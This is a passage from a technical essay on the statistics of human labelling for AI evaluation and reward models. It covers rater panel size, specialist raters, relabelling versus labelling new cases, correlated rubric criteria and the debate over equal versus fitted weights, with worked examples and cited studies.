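Suppose W is 0.09, B is 0.01 and the budget covers 1,000 labels. The bound is 0.00109 with ten raters giving 100 labels each, 0.00019 with a hundred raters giving ten each, and 0.0001 with a thousand raters giving one each. It is always lowest with one label per rater, though Barreto and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be feasible. The bound also leaves out the cost of recruiting and training each rater.

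However, *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (Wang, So and Vinayak, 2024) proves that spreading labels this thinly can destroy information. In its model, items are points in a d-dimensional space, and each person prefers whichever item is closer to a personal ideal. Everyone measures distance by the same unknown rule, which takes d(d+1)/2 numbers to specify. With five dimensions, there are 15 shared unknowns and five more for each person's ideal. Even if people report exactly how strongly they prefer one item, five comparisons give only five equations per person, and some choice of ideal will satisfy them whatever the shared rule is. Even infinitely many people therefore reveal nothing about the rule if each answers only five questions. A sixth answer from each person adds one equation that constrains the rule, so by this count about 15 people could be enough. The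 exception is when items lie in low-dimensional groups, such as answers that differ from one another on only two criteria. Even a few comparisons within such a group are informative.

Barreto and colleagues ask how well a sample of people represents a population, while Wang and colleagues try to recover a shared rule from people whose ideals could be anything. The four-term formula avoids Wang and colleagues' problem by assuming that personal departures from the shared weights average zero. Under that assumption, one label each from many people can be used to estimate the shared weights. Where the assumption is doubtful, each rater has to label more cases than there are criteria.

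### Raters who each understand a few criteria

A pharmacist may be able to judge whether an answer about antidepressants is accurate, but not whether its tone suits a frightened patient. Suppose each rater can competently judge c of the d criteria, and each criterion needs q competent judgements. The panel then needs qd competent judgements in total. Each rater supplies at most c of them, so the panel needs at least qd/c raters. If there are 30 criteria, each needing three competent judgements, and each rater can competently judge three criteria, the panel needs at least 30 raters. If each rater could judge all 30 criteria, three raters would be enough.

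Thirty raters are enough only if someone knows which raters are competent on which criteria. Suppose all 30 vote yes or no on every criterion, and on each one three specialists are always right and the other 27 guess. The majority is right if at least 13 of the guessers are right, which happens 64.9% of the time. If exactly 12 are right, the vote is tied. This happens 13.0% of the time, and a coin toss then gives the right answer in half the cases. Voting therefore gives the right answer about 71% of the time, while counting only the three specialists' votes would always give it.

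Adding raters in the same proportions helps, but slowly. If one rater in d is a specialist, k raters include k/d votes that are always correct, while the guessers' votes produce a random margin of about √k in either direction. The specialists reliably decide the result only when k/d is well above √k, so k has to grow with d². With one specialist in ten, a plain vote needs about 240 raters to be right 95% of the time. *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (2011) proves that, in the worst case, the number of labels majority voting needs per question grows at least with the inverse square of the crowd's quality, which here is the share of specialists.

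### Models in which skill depends on the type of task

Shah and Yu (2017) introduced the d-type specialisation model in *Reducing Crowdsourcing to Graphon Estimation, Statistically*. In this model, each yes-or-no task and each rater has one of d types. Raters are right with probability p on tasks of their own type and guess on the rest. If a panel answers a separate question about each criterion, the criteria can serve as the types.

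Shah and Yu's method finds the specialists without knowing any correct answers. All the raters first label a common set of tasks, and the method groups those who often agree. For each later task, it collects labels from every group and uses the majority answer from the group with the most lopsided vote, since guessers tend to split evenly. To keep the share of wrong answers below α, the method needs at most 16d/(2p−1)² × ln(6d/α) labels per task, while the number needed for a plain majority vote grows with d².

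In Kim and Chung (2020), in *Crowdsourced Labeling for Worker-Task Specialization Model*, raters outside their field may do better than guessing. If they are right with probability p₀, the number of labels per task that guarantees the required accuracy is

2d² ln(1/α) / ((2p−1) + (d−1)(2p₀−1))²

for a plain vote, and

2d ln(1/α) / ((2p−1)² + (d−1)(2p₀−1)²)

for a vote that gives each rater the ideal weight on each task. The table applies these formulas to specialists who are right 90% of the time and a required accuracy of 95%.

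| Types, d | Plain vote, others guess | Ideal weights, others guess | Plain vote, others 60% right | Ideal weights, others 60% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 234 | 47 | 59 | 37 |
| 10 | 936 | 94 | 89 | 60 |
| 40 | about 15,000 | 374 | 130 | 109 |

These numbers are safe upper limits, and a normal approximation gives less than half as many raters for the plain vote when the others guess. In that case, the number of raters needed grows with d² for the plain vote and with d for the ideal vote. When the others are right 60% of the time, both numbers level off at about 150, because even an all-amateur panel reaches the right answer if it is large enough and its members err independently.

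Kim, Lee and Chung (2021) proved in *A Worker-Task Specialization Model for Crowdsourcing* that these growth rates also hold when nobody knows the raters' types in advance, apart from a logarithmic factor when outsiders guess. Their method gives a weight of 1 to raters in the group that seems to match the task and 1/√(d−1) to everyone else. For a fixed number of equally common types, their guarantee requires the number of tasks to grow slightly faster than the number of raters.

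For small rubrics, the guarantees are less impressive than the growth rates. At 95% accuracy, Shah and Yu's limit is lower than the plain vote's only when there are more than 20 types. Results on real data were better. Kim and colleagues paid 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online task marketplace, to each label 400 photographs of American football, baseball, soccer and basketball players by whether the athlete was over 30. Workers were right 89% to 95% of the time on their best sport and 45% to 61% on the others. The researchers used these same accuracy rates to assign each worker a sport, which exaggerates the difference somewhat. But someone guessing on 100 photographs per sport would typically score only about 55% on their best sport, so most of the difference is probably real.

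On the football photographs, a randomly chosen worker was right about 61% of the time. Nine such workers voting independently would be right about 76% of the time, compared with 89% for a single football specialist. A second experiment, on whether films and series came out after 2018, showed more overlap between fields. Action specialists, for example, were right 81% of the time on science fiction.

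In both experiments, Kim and colleagues' method beat the other methods that weren't given the task types, and a version that was given them did even better. A rubric provides this information if raters score each criterion separately, because each score is for a known criterion. An overall score combines a specialist's knowledge of some criteria with guesses about the rest.

### Specialists who can only rule answers out

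Sometimes nobody on the panel can identify the right answer, but some raters can rule out wrong ones. A cardiologist, for example, may be sure that a patient's disease is not cardiovascular without knowing what it is. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) showed in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* how to measure an AI system's accuracy from such judgements.

Suppose a question has M possible answers, each in a different specialist's field. The method picks one answer at random and asks its specialist whether it is correct. A yes gives an ordinary label, and a no rules out one answer. If the AI system chose the right answer, it always avoids the one that the specialist ruled out. If it chose a wrong answer, there is a 1 in M−1 chance that the specialist ruled out that very answer. So if the system's accuracy is A, the share of cases in which it avoids the ruled-out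 answer is

w = 1 − (1−A)/(M−1)

and rearranging gives A = (M−1)w − (M−2). With four options, a system that avoids the ruled-out answer 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%.

Multiplying w by M−1 also multiplies its sampling error. Yin and colleagues show that matching the precision of one ordinary label takes 1 + (M−2)/A labels that only rule out an option, where A is the system's accuracy. That is 3.9 labels with four options and an accuracy of 70%, and 71 with 16 options and an accuracy of 20%. Even a nearly perfect system needs about M−1, so the number of labels grows with the number of options. On average, though, one question in M gets a yes, which gives an ordinary label. If both kinds of label count, matching one ordinary label in the 16-option example takes about 13 questions instead of 71.

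The experimental results matched the formula's predictions. On MedQA, a set of four-option medical questions, 300 labels that each ruled out one answer gave an accuracy estimate of 92.7%, the same as the full answer key. The estimate's standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for 300 ordinary labels. On 496 Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, labels that only ruled out industries gave an estimate of 10.8% with a standard deviation of 16.5 points, too imprecise to be useful. The method estimates a system's overall accuracy and does not show which individual answers are right. Yin and colleagues also used such estimates to guide an automatic search for better AI workflows, and the resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks.

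The researchers generated the labels in these experiments from the answer keys, without using specialists. Real specialists would sometimes reject a correct answer in their own field, and multiplying by M−1 magnifies such mistakes. If specialists rejected 15% of the correct answers in their fields, with 16 options per question, only about 1% of all the ruled-out answers would be correct. But a system with a true accuracy of 80% would appear to be only about 68% accurate, and collecting more labels would not correct the estimate.

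## How many labelled cases many criteria require

A developer who trains a reward model wants a rule that can score cases nobody has rated. If the rule is a weighted sum of d criteria, it has d weights, and learning them takes at least d labelled cases. Adding raters to the same cases cannot make up for having too few cases.

Three of the hospital's criteria are accuracy, completeness and safety, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8. Answer A scores +1 on accuracy, 0 on completeness and +1 on safety, so its target value is 1.3. Answer B scores 0, +1 and +1, so its target value is 1.1. A rule with weights of 1.3, 1.1 and 0 gives the same two values without counting safety. A thousand raters could confirm both values very precisely without showing which rule is right. A third answer that scores −1 on safety and 0 on the other two criteria would distinguish the two rules, because its value is −0.8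 under the hospital's weights and 0 under the other rule.

The two rules have to give the third answer different values. An answer that scores +0.5, +0.5 and +1 would not work, because it is halfway between A and B and both rules give it a value of 1.2.

### The excess error of a fitted rule

Real labels contain noise, so a good rule needs many more than d cases. Suppose a statistician knows the criterion scores of n cases and the average label that k raters gave each one. Least squares finds the weights that minimise the squared differences between the rule's scores and those labels. If w is the list of weights that the panel applies on average, the average label of case i is

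w·x_i + u_i

where u_i combines the shared error on that case with the average of the private slips. Its variance is s² + σ²/k. The excess error is the average squared difference, on new cases, between the fitted rule's scores and w·x.

When the criteria are uncorrelated and n is much larger than d, the error in one fitted weight is roughly an average of n products, each of them a case's score on that criterion multiplied by u_i. The scores have variance 1, so each product has variance s² + σ²/k, and the weight's error has variance (s² + σ²/k)/n. On a new case, each of the d criteria adds that much variance to the rule's score. The excess error is therefore approximately

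(s² + σ²/k)·d/n

The formula also holds for correlated criteria, although the individual weights then become less stable. If the criterion scores are normally distributed, replacing n with n − d − 1 makes the formula exact.

### A budget of 1,000 labels

Suppose there are 20 criteria, s² is 0.2, σ² is 0.8 and the budget covers 1,000 labels.

| Labels per case | Cases | Variance of u | Excess error, approximate | Excess error, exact |
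|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.36 | 0.036 | 0.040 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.28 | 0.056 | 0.071 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.24 | 0.096 | 0.166 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.22 | 0.216 | infinite |

With a fixed budget of B labels, it is best to label each case once. If each case gets k labels, the number of cases n is B/k, and the approximate formula becomes d(s²k + σ²)/B, which rises with k whenever s² is above zero. Relabelling a case reduces only the private noise, while labelling new cases also averages out the shared errors.

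A careful rater whose labels have an error variance of 0.1 reaches an excess error of 0.1 × 20/200 = 0.010 on 200 cases. That is half the excess error of the best hurried design, with a fifth as many labels. The careful rater remains the better choice until one careful label costs ten times as much as a hurried one by the approximate formula, or about eight times as much by the exact formula.

These comparisons leave out the cost of obtaining cases. If a case costs *a* times as much as a label, the best number of labels per case is √(*a*σ²/s²). With the variances above, that is two labels when *a* = 1 and four when *a* = 4. Relabelling therefore makes more sense for biopsies, which are expensive to obtain, than for chatbot answers.

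Personal misweighting is a further reason to collect only one label per case, if the labels come from different people. When τ² is 0.01, having the same five raters label all 200 cases adds dτ²/k = 0.04 to the error. If 1,000 different people label one case each, their personal misweighting acts as extra noise and adds only about 0.004.

### Errors that more cases do not remove

As the number of cases grows, a rule fitted to many different raters converges on θ + b, the intended weights plus the shared misweighting. In the hospital example, b alone adds 0.36 to the squared error. A rule fitted to 1,000 hurried labels on separate answers would have a total squared error of about 0.363, and one fitted to a million would still have 0.360.

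The rule would still be more accurate than any panel of hurried raters, whose error cannot fall below 0.45, because fitting the rule across many cases averages out the shared errors c_i. This advantage requires that the shared errors be unrelated to the criteria. It also requires someone to have scored every case accurately on every criterion, which is much of why a careful rater is expensive.

Evidence from reward models also suggests that more cases don't make up for poor labels. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs to a small starting set produced almost no improvement, while adding curated pairs produced steady gains. With about 290,000 curated pairs, a model with 8 billion parameters outperformed the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion. The uncurated pairs could have had many faults besides shared misweighting, so the experiment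 doesn't show which fault mattered.

### Sample sizes in learning theory

Learning theory also shows, without assuming least squares, that the number of cases needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to d. A weighted sum with a cut-off can fit any yes-or-no labels, even random ones, on d + 1 suitably varied cases. With 40 criteria, a perfect fit to 41 such cases is therefore no evidence that the weights are right.

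Raters often compare two cases instead of scoring each one, and this complicates the analysis because comparisons that share a case are not independent. Kadıoğlu, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons*, handle this dependence. In their model, N cases have normally distributed criterion scores, and a rater compares M randomly chosen pairs. The probability of preferring one case rises with its advantage in weighted score. To estimate the weights (up to a common scale) within an error of ε, it is enough that

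N/(log N)² is of order d/(ε²λ)

M is of order dN(log N)³/(ε²λ)

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the criteria's covariance table, a number that approaches zero when some criteria nearly duplicate others. These bounds describe growth and have unspecified constants, so they don't give a number of cases for a particular project. Apart from the logarithms, doubling the number of criteria doubles the number of cases, and halving the permitted error quadruples it.

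Kadıoğlu and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data with 10 to 250 criteria. They looked for the smallest number of labelled cases at which the estimated weights pointed within 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees) of the true ones. If the criteria are uncorrelated, scores from weights 0.3 radians off correlate at about 0.96 with the true scores. The required number of cases grew linearly with the number of criteria, whether the rater was wrong 0%, 20% or 40% of the time.

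They also held the number of cases at 2,500 and kept adding comparisons. The error fell at first, but hardly improved after N log N comparisons, which is about 20,000 if the logarithm is natural, out of over three million possible pairs. We can learn how a rater ranks those cases by adding comparisons, but we need new cases to learn how the rater would handle other combinations of criteria. The experiments suggest that the theoretical requirement for M is higher than necessary.

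A learner can need far fewer labelled cases than it has parameters. Kadıoğlu and colleagues mention a neural network with 5.9 million parameters that other researchers trained on comparisons among just 80 images. Its test score of 0.92 means that, given one image from each class, such as diseased and healthy, it would rank the pair correctly 92% of the time.

*Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of weights that have to be estimated from human labels. It describes each AI system by its proficiency in a few hidden skills, each prompt by how much it demands those skills, and each rater by how much weight they give each skill. The method first learns the descriptions of systems and prompts from plentiful AI ratings, then freezes them and uses human labels to fit only the human rater's weights and the cut-offs between grades. With as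 little as 10% of the human labels, it recovered rankings of AI systems within categories of prompts. If people care about a quality that affects none of the AI ratings, the frozen descriptions probably won't include it, and more human labels at the second stage can't add it.

### Labelling training cases once or repeatedly

In *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014) asked whether to spend the next dollar on a second label for an old case or a first label for a new one. They studied yes-or-no classification, using simulated workers who were equally accurate and made independent mistakes. In the relabelling strategies, workers voted on each case until one answer had a majority.

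They found three conditions that favour relabelling:

- The learner is very flexible, or a simple learner has many features to weigh.
- The workers are moderately accurate.
- The budget is small.

Lin and colleagues illustrate the first condition with a learner that classifies people over 65 as senior citizens from their ages. If it can use only one cut-off age, a few wrong labels hardly matter, and extra cases near 65 help it place the cut-off. If it can divide the ages into any number of separate ranges, it may create a range around every wrong label. In simulations with 50 features, 500 labels and workers who were right 75% of the time, logistic regression and support vector machines (two relatively rigid methods) did best with one label per case. Decision trees, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers did better with relabelling.

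The second condition follows from the arithmetic of majority votes. If three workers are each right 55% of the time, their majority is right only 57.5% of the time. If each is right 75% of the time, the majority is right 84.4% of the time, a gain of more than nine points. At 95% individual accuracy, a majority vote can add little, and single labels are better.

A larger budget favours single labels because there are eventually enough correct labels to outweigh the wrong ones. In one simulation with decision trees, single labels overtook relabelling at about 60,000 labels when workers were 75% accurate, and at about 4,000 when they were 55% accurate.

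Lin and colleagues then trained logistic regression on 12 real datasets with simulated labelling errors. When workers were right 55% of the time, relabelling helped on the five datasets with 100 or more features but not on the other seven, which had between 4 and 60. When workers were right 75% of the time, relabelling did better than it had at 55%, but single labels were still better on some datasets.

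Under the excess-error formula, relabelling is never better when cases are free, for any number of criteria, but the formula applies only when there are more cases than weights. Three of the five datasets where relabelling helped had more features than the budget had labels, so the classifier might have been able to fit every label, including the wrong ones. Rubrics with 20 or 40 criteria are closer to the seven smaller datasets if someone supplies the criterion scores. A reward model that has to work out the criteria from raw text is a much more flexible learner, and experiments on such learners have had mixed results. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) cites one by Chen and colleagues in which single labels were better for fine-tuning language models at realistic noise levels, and another in which repeated labels were better for some decision trees when the labels were very noisy.

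Another option is to relabel only the cases that look wrong. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) reports that choosing these cases systematically is more effective than double-checking at random. It also argues that asking the same expert again can substitute for asking a pool of raters. This is plausible for slips of attention, but an expert who overvalues clear writing will probably do so again.

### Labels for comparing two systems

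Dorner and Hardt proved that, for a large enough budget, one label per case gives the best chance of picking the better of two yes-or-no classifiers. Lin and colleagues assumed that test sets, unlike training sets, need highly accurate labels, but the proof shows that this is often false for such comparisons.

Suppose the better of two classifiers is right on an extra share ε of the cases, and each label is right with probability q. When a label is wrong, the classifier that misjudged the case is scored as correct, so the expected lead in the test shrinks to (2q − 1)ε. When q is 0.75, the measured lead is half the real one. A majority of three labels is right 84.4% of the time and raises the measured lead to 69% of the real one, which is 1.375 times as large. The number of cases needed to detect a lead falls roughly with the square of its size, so each triple-labelled case is worth 1.375²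 = 1.89 single-labelled ones. A triple-labelled case requires three labels but is never worth more than 2.25 single-labelled cases, whatever q is.

This calculation relies on an upper bound on the probability of error, so it doesn't prove that single labels are better. Dorner and Hardt's proof uses Cramér's theorem, which describes how fast the probability of rare errors falls as the sample grows. They also checked nearly five billion combinations of accuracies and sample sizes and found no meaningful exception under their assumptions. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) similarly found, using real ratings, that rankings were consistently more stable in studies with one rating per document than in studies with two ratings on half as many documents.

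Dorner and Hardt's main assumption is that labels are at least as accurate on cases that only the better classifier gets right as on cases that only the worse one gets right. This assumption can fail when raters misweight criteria in the same way. Suppose only the better system is right on 12% of cases, only the worse system is right on 8%, and the worse system writes more clearly. Hurried raters who overvalue clarity might label the first group correctly 60% of the time and the second group 70%. The better system's expected lead is then 0.12 × 0.2 − 0.08 × 0.4 = −0.008, so it will probably lose, and adding cases makes that more certain. A majority vote of 19 raters per case would restore its lead if their errors were independent within each group. If more than half the raters misjudge the first group, adding raters makes the result worse.

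Dorner and Hardt found that single labels still did better in two-thirds of the combinations that violated this assumption. They accept repeated labels when cases are expensive, or when someone needs to know a classifier's exact error rate and not just which classifier is better.

### Labels for the spread of opinion

Some evaluations have to measure how people's opinions are divided. If 60% of people consider a comment toxic, an estimate of that share from five random raters will typically be off by 22 percentage points, and one from a hundred raters by about five. Labels on other comments can't replace having many raters for the same comment, and neither can a single careful rater's verdict.

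Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, simulated this choice between more cases and more raters per case. They fitted their simulator to five sets of human labels. For each case, one model's answers followed the same distribution as the human labels, while a second model's answers were partly random. They then looked for the smallest budget needed to distinguish the models at the conventional 5% significance level. They used several measures, including accuracy against the most common human label and total variation, which adds up the differences between how often the model and the humans gave each answer. The table gives their results when the second model's distribution was 30% noise.

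| Labels that the simulation imitated | Accuracy: total labels | Accuracy: best number per case | Total variation: total labels | Total variation: best number per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of online comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensiveness, raters from 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, point of view | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
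| Tweets about jobs, job changes | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

For accuracy, one or two labels per case were best on four of the five datasets, which agrees with Dorner and Hardt. The fifth dataset has 12 possible answers, so finding the most common one may take many raters. For total variation, the best designs used at least 40 labels per case. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) had already found that as many as 100 responses per item can make comparisons more reproducible on a fixed budget.

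Writing for Google Research, Korn and Welty conclude in *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026) that the usual three to five raters are often too few and that evaluators often need more than ten. That advice applies to measuring the range of opinion. For majority-vote accuracy, they too recommend more cases. Even for total variation, the best number of raters depends on the statistical test. With the same budgets, Pandita and colleagues got the narrowest confidence intervals with between one and eight labels per case.

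The designs with the most raters also contain very few cases. A budget of 1,000 labels with 120 per comment covers only eight comments, and 250 labels with 240 per tweet covers one. That may be enough to distinguish two simulated models when one is noisier in the same way on every case, but it would be useless for learning 20 weights or discovering that a chatbot is unsafe on one particular subject. The simulation drew as many answers from each model as from the human raters, so some of the benefit of a large panel may come from measuring the models more precisely. The team did not collect new labels to test its recommendations.

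The simulation treated every label as independent, although real raters usually label many cases. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) resampled real labels to test how much this matters. In the toxicity dataset, the same raters labelled batches of 20 comments. When the resampling ignored these batches, 500 labels seemed enough to distinguish the models by accuracy, but keeping the batches together raised the requirement to 2,500. Personal misweighting would have this effect, because a rater who is too strict about swearing is too strict about it throughout the batch.

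One label per comment remained best for accuracy in the toxicity data, but the best designs for accuracy now used 40 labels per case on the chatbot conversations and 100 on the 21-country dataset. These results are consistent with Dorner and Hardt's theorem, because their classifiers give one fixed answer per case, while these simulated models gave as many answers as there were raters and took the most common one. Single labels are therefore a safe default for accuracy only when the systems' answers are fixed.

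### The cost of reaching agreement

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, asks how long people and AI systems take to coordinate when there are many objectives and participants, which is a different question from how many labelled cases are needed. The later version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, defines alignment as N agents, including humans, approximately agreeing on M objectives with high probability, and proves a lower bound on the communication this requires. With enough objectives or agents, even perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power must communicate a substantial amount.

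The bound is relevant to a committee that has to agree on a rubric before anyone starts rating. It doesn't give the number of raters or labelled cases needed to learn the rubric's weights, because raters can label cases separately and a statistician can pool their labels without the raters having to agree. It also doesn't show whether a panel or one careful rater is more accurate.

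## What correlation among the criteria changes

Work that is good in one way tends to be good in others. A chatbot that describes drug interactions accurately usually also covers the important ones, so accuracy and completeness are correlated. This correlation makes the weights on the criteria harder to learn from labels. It also makes wrong weights less harmful, but only if new cases resemble the old ones.

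### Criterion correlation, halo and rater-error correlation

People who call ratings correlated can mean any of three things:

- Criterion correlation (ρ) belongs to the cases. The more accurate answers are also the more complete ones, whoever reads them.
- The halo effect belongs to one rater's scores. A rater who likes an answer's warm tone gives it a higher score for accuracy too.
- Rater-error correlation (r) belongs to the panel. Two raters believe the same false claim and both score the answer too high.

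Criterion correlation can't be separated from halo using one rater's scores alone. Suppose the score on each criterion is the sum of the true score, an overall impression of the case unrelated to its quality, and an independent error. If the impression has variance H, the covariance between one rater's accuracy and clarity scores is ρ + H. If raters form their impressions independently, the covariance between one rater's accuracy scores and another's clarity scores is only ρ. With ρ = 0.3 and H = 0.4, the two covariances are 0.7 and 0.3, and their difference is H, the variance due to halo.

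If the same confident style impresses every rater, both covariances are 0.7, and comparing them doesn't reveal the halo. The raters share this error, so it also raises r, and a larger panel doesn't remove it.

### How correlation hides the weights

Suppose every pair of the d criteria correlates at ρ. The sum of a case's scores has variance d + d(d−1)ρ. Dividing the sum by √d, so that the squared weights add up to 1, gives a variance of 1 + (d−1)ρ. The difference between two scores has variance 2 − 2ρ, and dividing the difference by √2 gives a variance of 1 − ρ.

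These two numbers are the eigenvalues of Σ, which measure how much the cases vary along uncorrelated directions. One direction is overall quality, and the other d−1 are contrasts, meaning weighted sums whose weights add up to zero, such as accuracy minus clarity. With 20 criteria and ρ = 0.5, the eigenvalues are 10.5 for overall quality and 0.5 for every contrast, so the cases provide plenty of information about how raters respond to overall quality but little about how they trade one criterion against another.

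*The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (Sharma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the instability of fitted weights to these small eigenvalues. If the label errors have variance V, fitting the weights to n cases gives an estimate with a variance of about V/(nλ) along a direction with eigenvalue λ. The variance of a contrast therefore grows as 1/(1−ρ).

Correlation among the criteria doesn't make predictions on similar cases less accurate. A mistake along a direction adds to the squared error in proportion to how much cases vary in that direction, so each direction contributes V/(nλ) × λ = V/n, and the total is Vd/n whatever ρ is. The table shows results for 20 criteria, 1,000 labelled cases and V = 1. In the last column, the fitted rule is applied to new cases in which the criteria are uncorrelated.

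| ρ in the labelled cases | Typical error in the difference between two weights | Excess error on similar cases | Excess error when the criteria come apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 1.90 |

If the 20 criteria are equally important and the target has variance 1 in the labelled cases, then at ρ = 0.9 its variance in the new cases is only 0.055. An excess error of 0.19 is more than three times that variance, so giving every new case the same score would be more accurate than using the fitted rule.

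The remedy is to label cases in which the criteria disagree. At ρ = 0.9, a case from a set with uncorrelated criteria gives, on average, ten times as much information about a contrast as an ordinary case. A hospital could request labels for answers that are accurate but curt, or charming but wrong, though it would first have to find or write them.

Sharma and colleagues demonstrated the problem on physical data. One of their datasets describes 21,263 superconducting materials by 81 features, which are used to predict the temperature at which each material becomes superconducting. With ten cases per feature, the model predicted well, but many of its weights varied from sample to sample by as much as their own average size. With 200 cases per feature, the weights became stable, and the model explained about 74% of the variance in both the cases used to fit it and new ones. But the mean and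 the geometric mean of atomic mass, which are nearly the same quantity, had weights of opposite sign.

A standard measure of this instability is the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of one feature's variance that the other features predict. Sharma and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that values above 10 are severe. Twenty equally correlated criteria reach that level at a ρ of about 0.9. In the superconductor data, the weighted mean of atomic radius had a factor of around 10,000 and one of the largest weights. Someone who fits a weighted sum to a panel's labels could easily make the same kind of mistake by treating the weights as a measure of what the raters care about.

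### The case for not caring about exact weights

If predictions survive such unstable weights, perhaps the weights don't matter much, as psychologists concluded in the 1970s. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared several ways of predicting an outcome from a handful of standardised scores. The table gives the correlation between each kind of prediction and the outcome in four of the studies.

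| Outcome | Judges | Weights inferred from the judges | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis in 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades of 90 Illinois students, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of 111 Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

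A formula that inferred the judges' weights and applied them the same way every time predicted outcomes better than the judges did, because it removed their slips. A reward model has the same advantage over the raters it learns from. But weighting every score equally did better still, and weights fitted to the actual outcomes did best only in the study with the most cases. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing and coding the relevant information but bad at combining it. In one study he describes, doctors coded biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical combination of their codings did.

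Wainer's theorem in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (1976) concerns d uncorrelated criteria whose true weights are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75. Wainer put the expected loss from using 0.5 for every weight at d/96 of the target's variance, but the proof leaves out the density of the uniform distribution. The correct figure is d/48, because a weight spread evenly over an interval of width 0.5 has variance 0.5²/12. With three criteria, the loss is only about 6%. However, the theorem covers any interval of the same width, and with 12 uncorrelated criteria whose weights range from 0 to 0.5, the expected loss from using 0.25 for every weight is a quarter of the target's variance.

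Wainer adds that correlation between the criteria reduces the loss, and the eigenvalues show when this is true. If the equal weight is the average of the true weights, the errors in the individual weights add up to zero, so together they form a contrast. The squared error is then

(1 − ρ) × the sum of (true weight − average weight)²

The small eigenvalue that makes contrasts hard to learn also means that mistakes in them have little effect on accuracy. Dawes borrows the term "flat maximum" to describe how little accuracy changes near the best weights.

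In the hospital example, the intended weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 average 0.36. Their squared differences from that average add up to 0.352, which is the squared error of equal weights when the criteria are uncorrelated. When ρ is 0.5, that error falls to 0.176. The hurried raters' shared weights have squared errors of 0.36 and 0.18 in the same two cases. A rule that weights all five criteria equally, and needs labels only to set its scale, would therefore be slightly more accurate than one fitted to a million hurried labels.

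### The dispute over equal weights

Wainer thought unequal weights were rarely worth using for prediction, even when the correct ones are known. Pruzek and Frederick replied in 1978 that equal weights help only in very limited situations. *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature* (De Rooij, Pratiwi and colleagues, 2019) explains the disagreement as a trade-off between bias and variance. Fitted weights are right on average, but they can be far off when the sample is small. Equal weights avoid this problem because they don't vary from one sample to the next, though they are usually wrong.

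Which error is larger depends on the number of cases, the noise in the labels and ρ. One example uses the hospital's five weights, normally distributed criterion scores, and labels with an error variance of 1 and no shared misweighting. In this example, fitted weights become more accurate than equal ones at about 18 cases when ρ is 0, 29 when ρ is 0.5 and 120 when ρ is 0.9. Dawes advised that fitted weights may need 15 or 20 cases per criterion, which would be 75 to 100 cases here. That is reasonable for strongly correlated criteria but too cautious for weakly correlated ones.

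With enough good labels, fitted weights do better than equal weights. Einhorn and Hogarth argued this for large samples in 1975, and Wainer disagreed. But the advantage of fitted weights can never exceed the loss from using equal weights, which is only 0.035 in this example when ρ = 0.9. A compromise is to start from equal weights and penalise departures from them, so that only differences the data clearly support remain. De Rooij and colleagues found that this helped predict symptoms of depression from nine questionnaire scales.

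None of these results covers what happens when the kind of case being judged changes. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, accept that equal weights can outperform estimated weights when the error in estimating the weights exceeds the true differences between them. They add that this literature hasn't shown that simple linear rules hold up better in new environments.

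### When the weights matter again

Two criteria are enough to show where the argument for equal weights stops working. If the true weights are 3 and 1, the correlation between an equally weighted score and the target is

(4 + 4ρ) / √((2 + 2ρ)(10 + 6ρ))

The table gives this correlation for several values of ρ, along with the corresponding results when the second criterion should count against a case.

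| ρ | True weights 3 and 1 | True weights 3 and −1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

At ρ = 0.5, giving the second criterion three times its proper weight relative to the first barely matters, but giving it the wrong sign is a serious error. Raters do get signs wrong in practice. For example, a hospital may value accuracy and want to penalise unwarranted confidence, while its raters treat confidence as evidence of quality.

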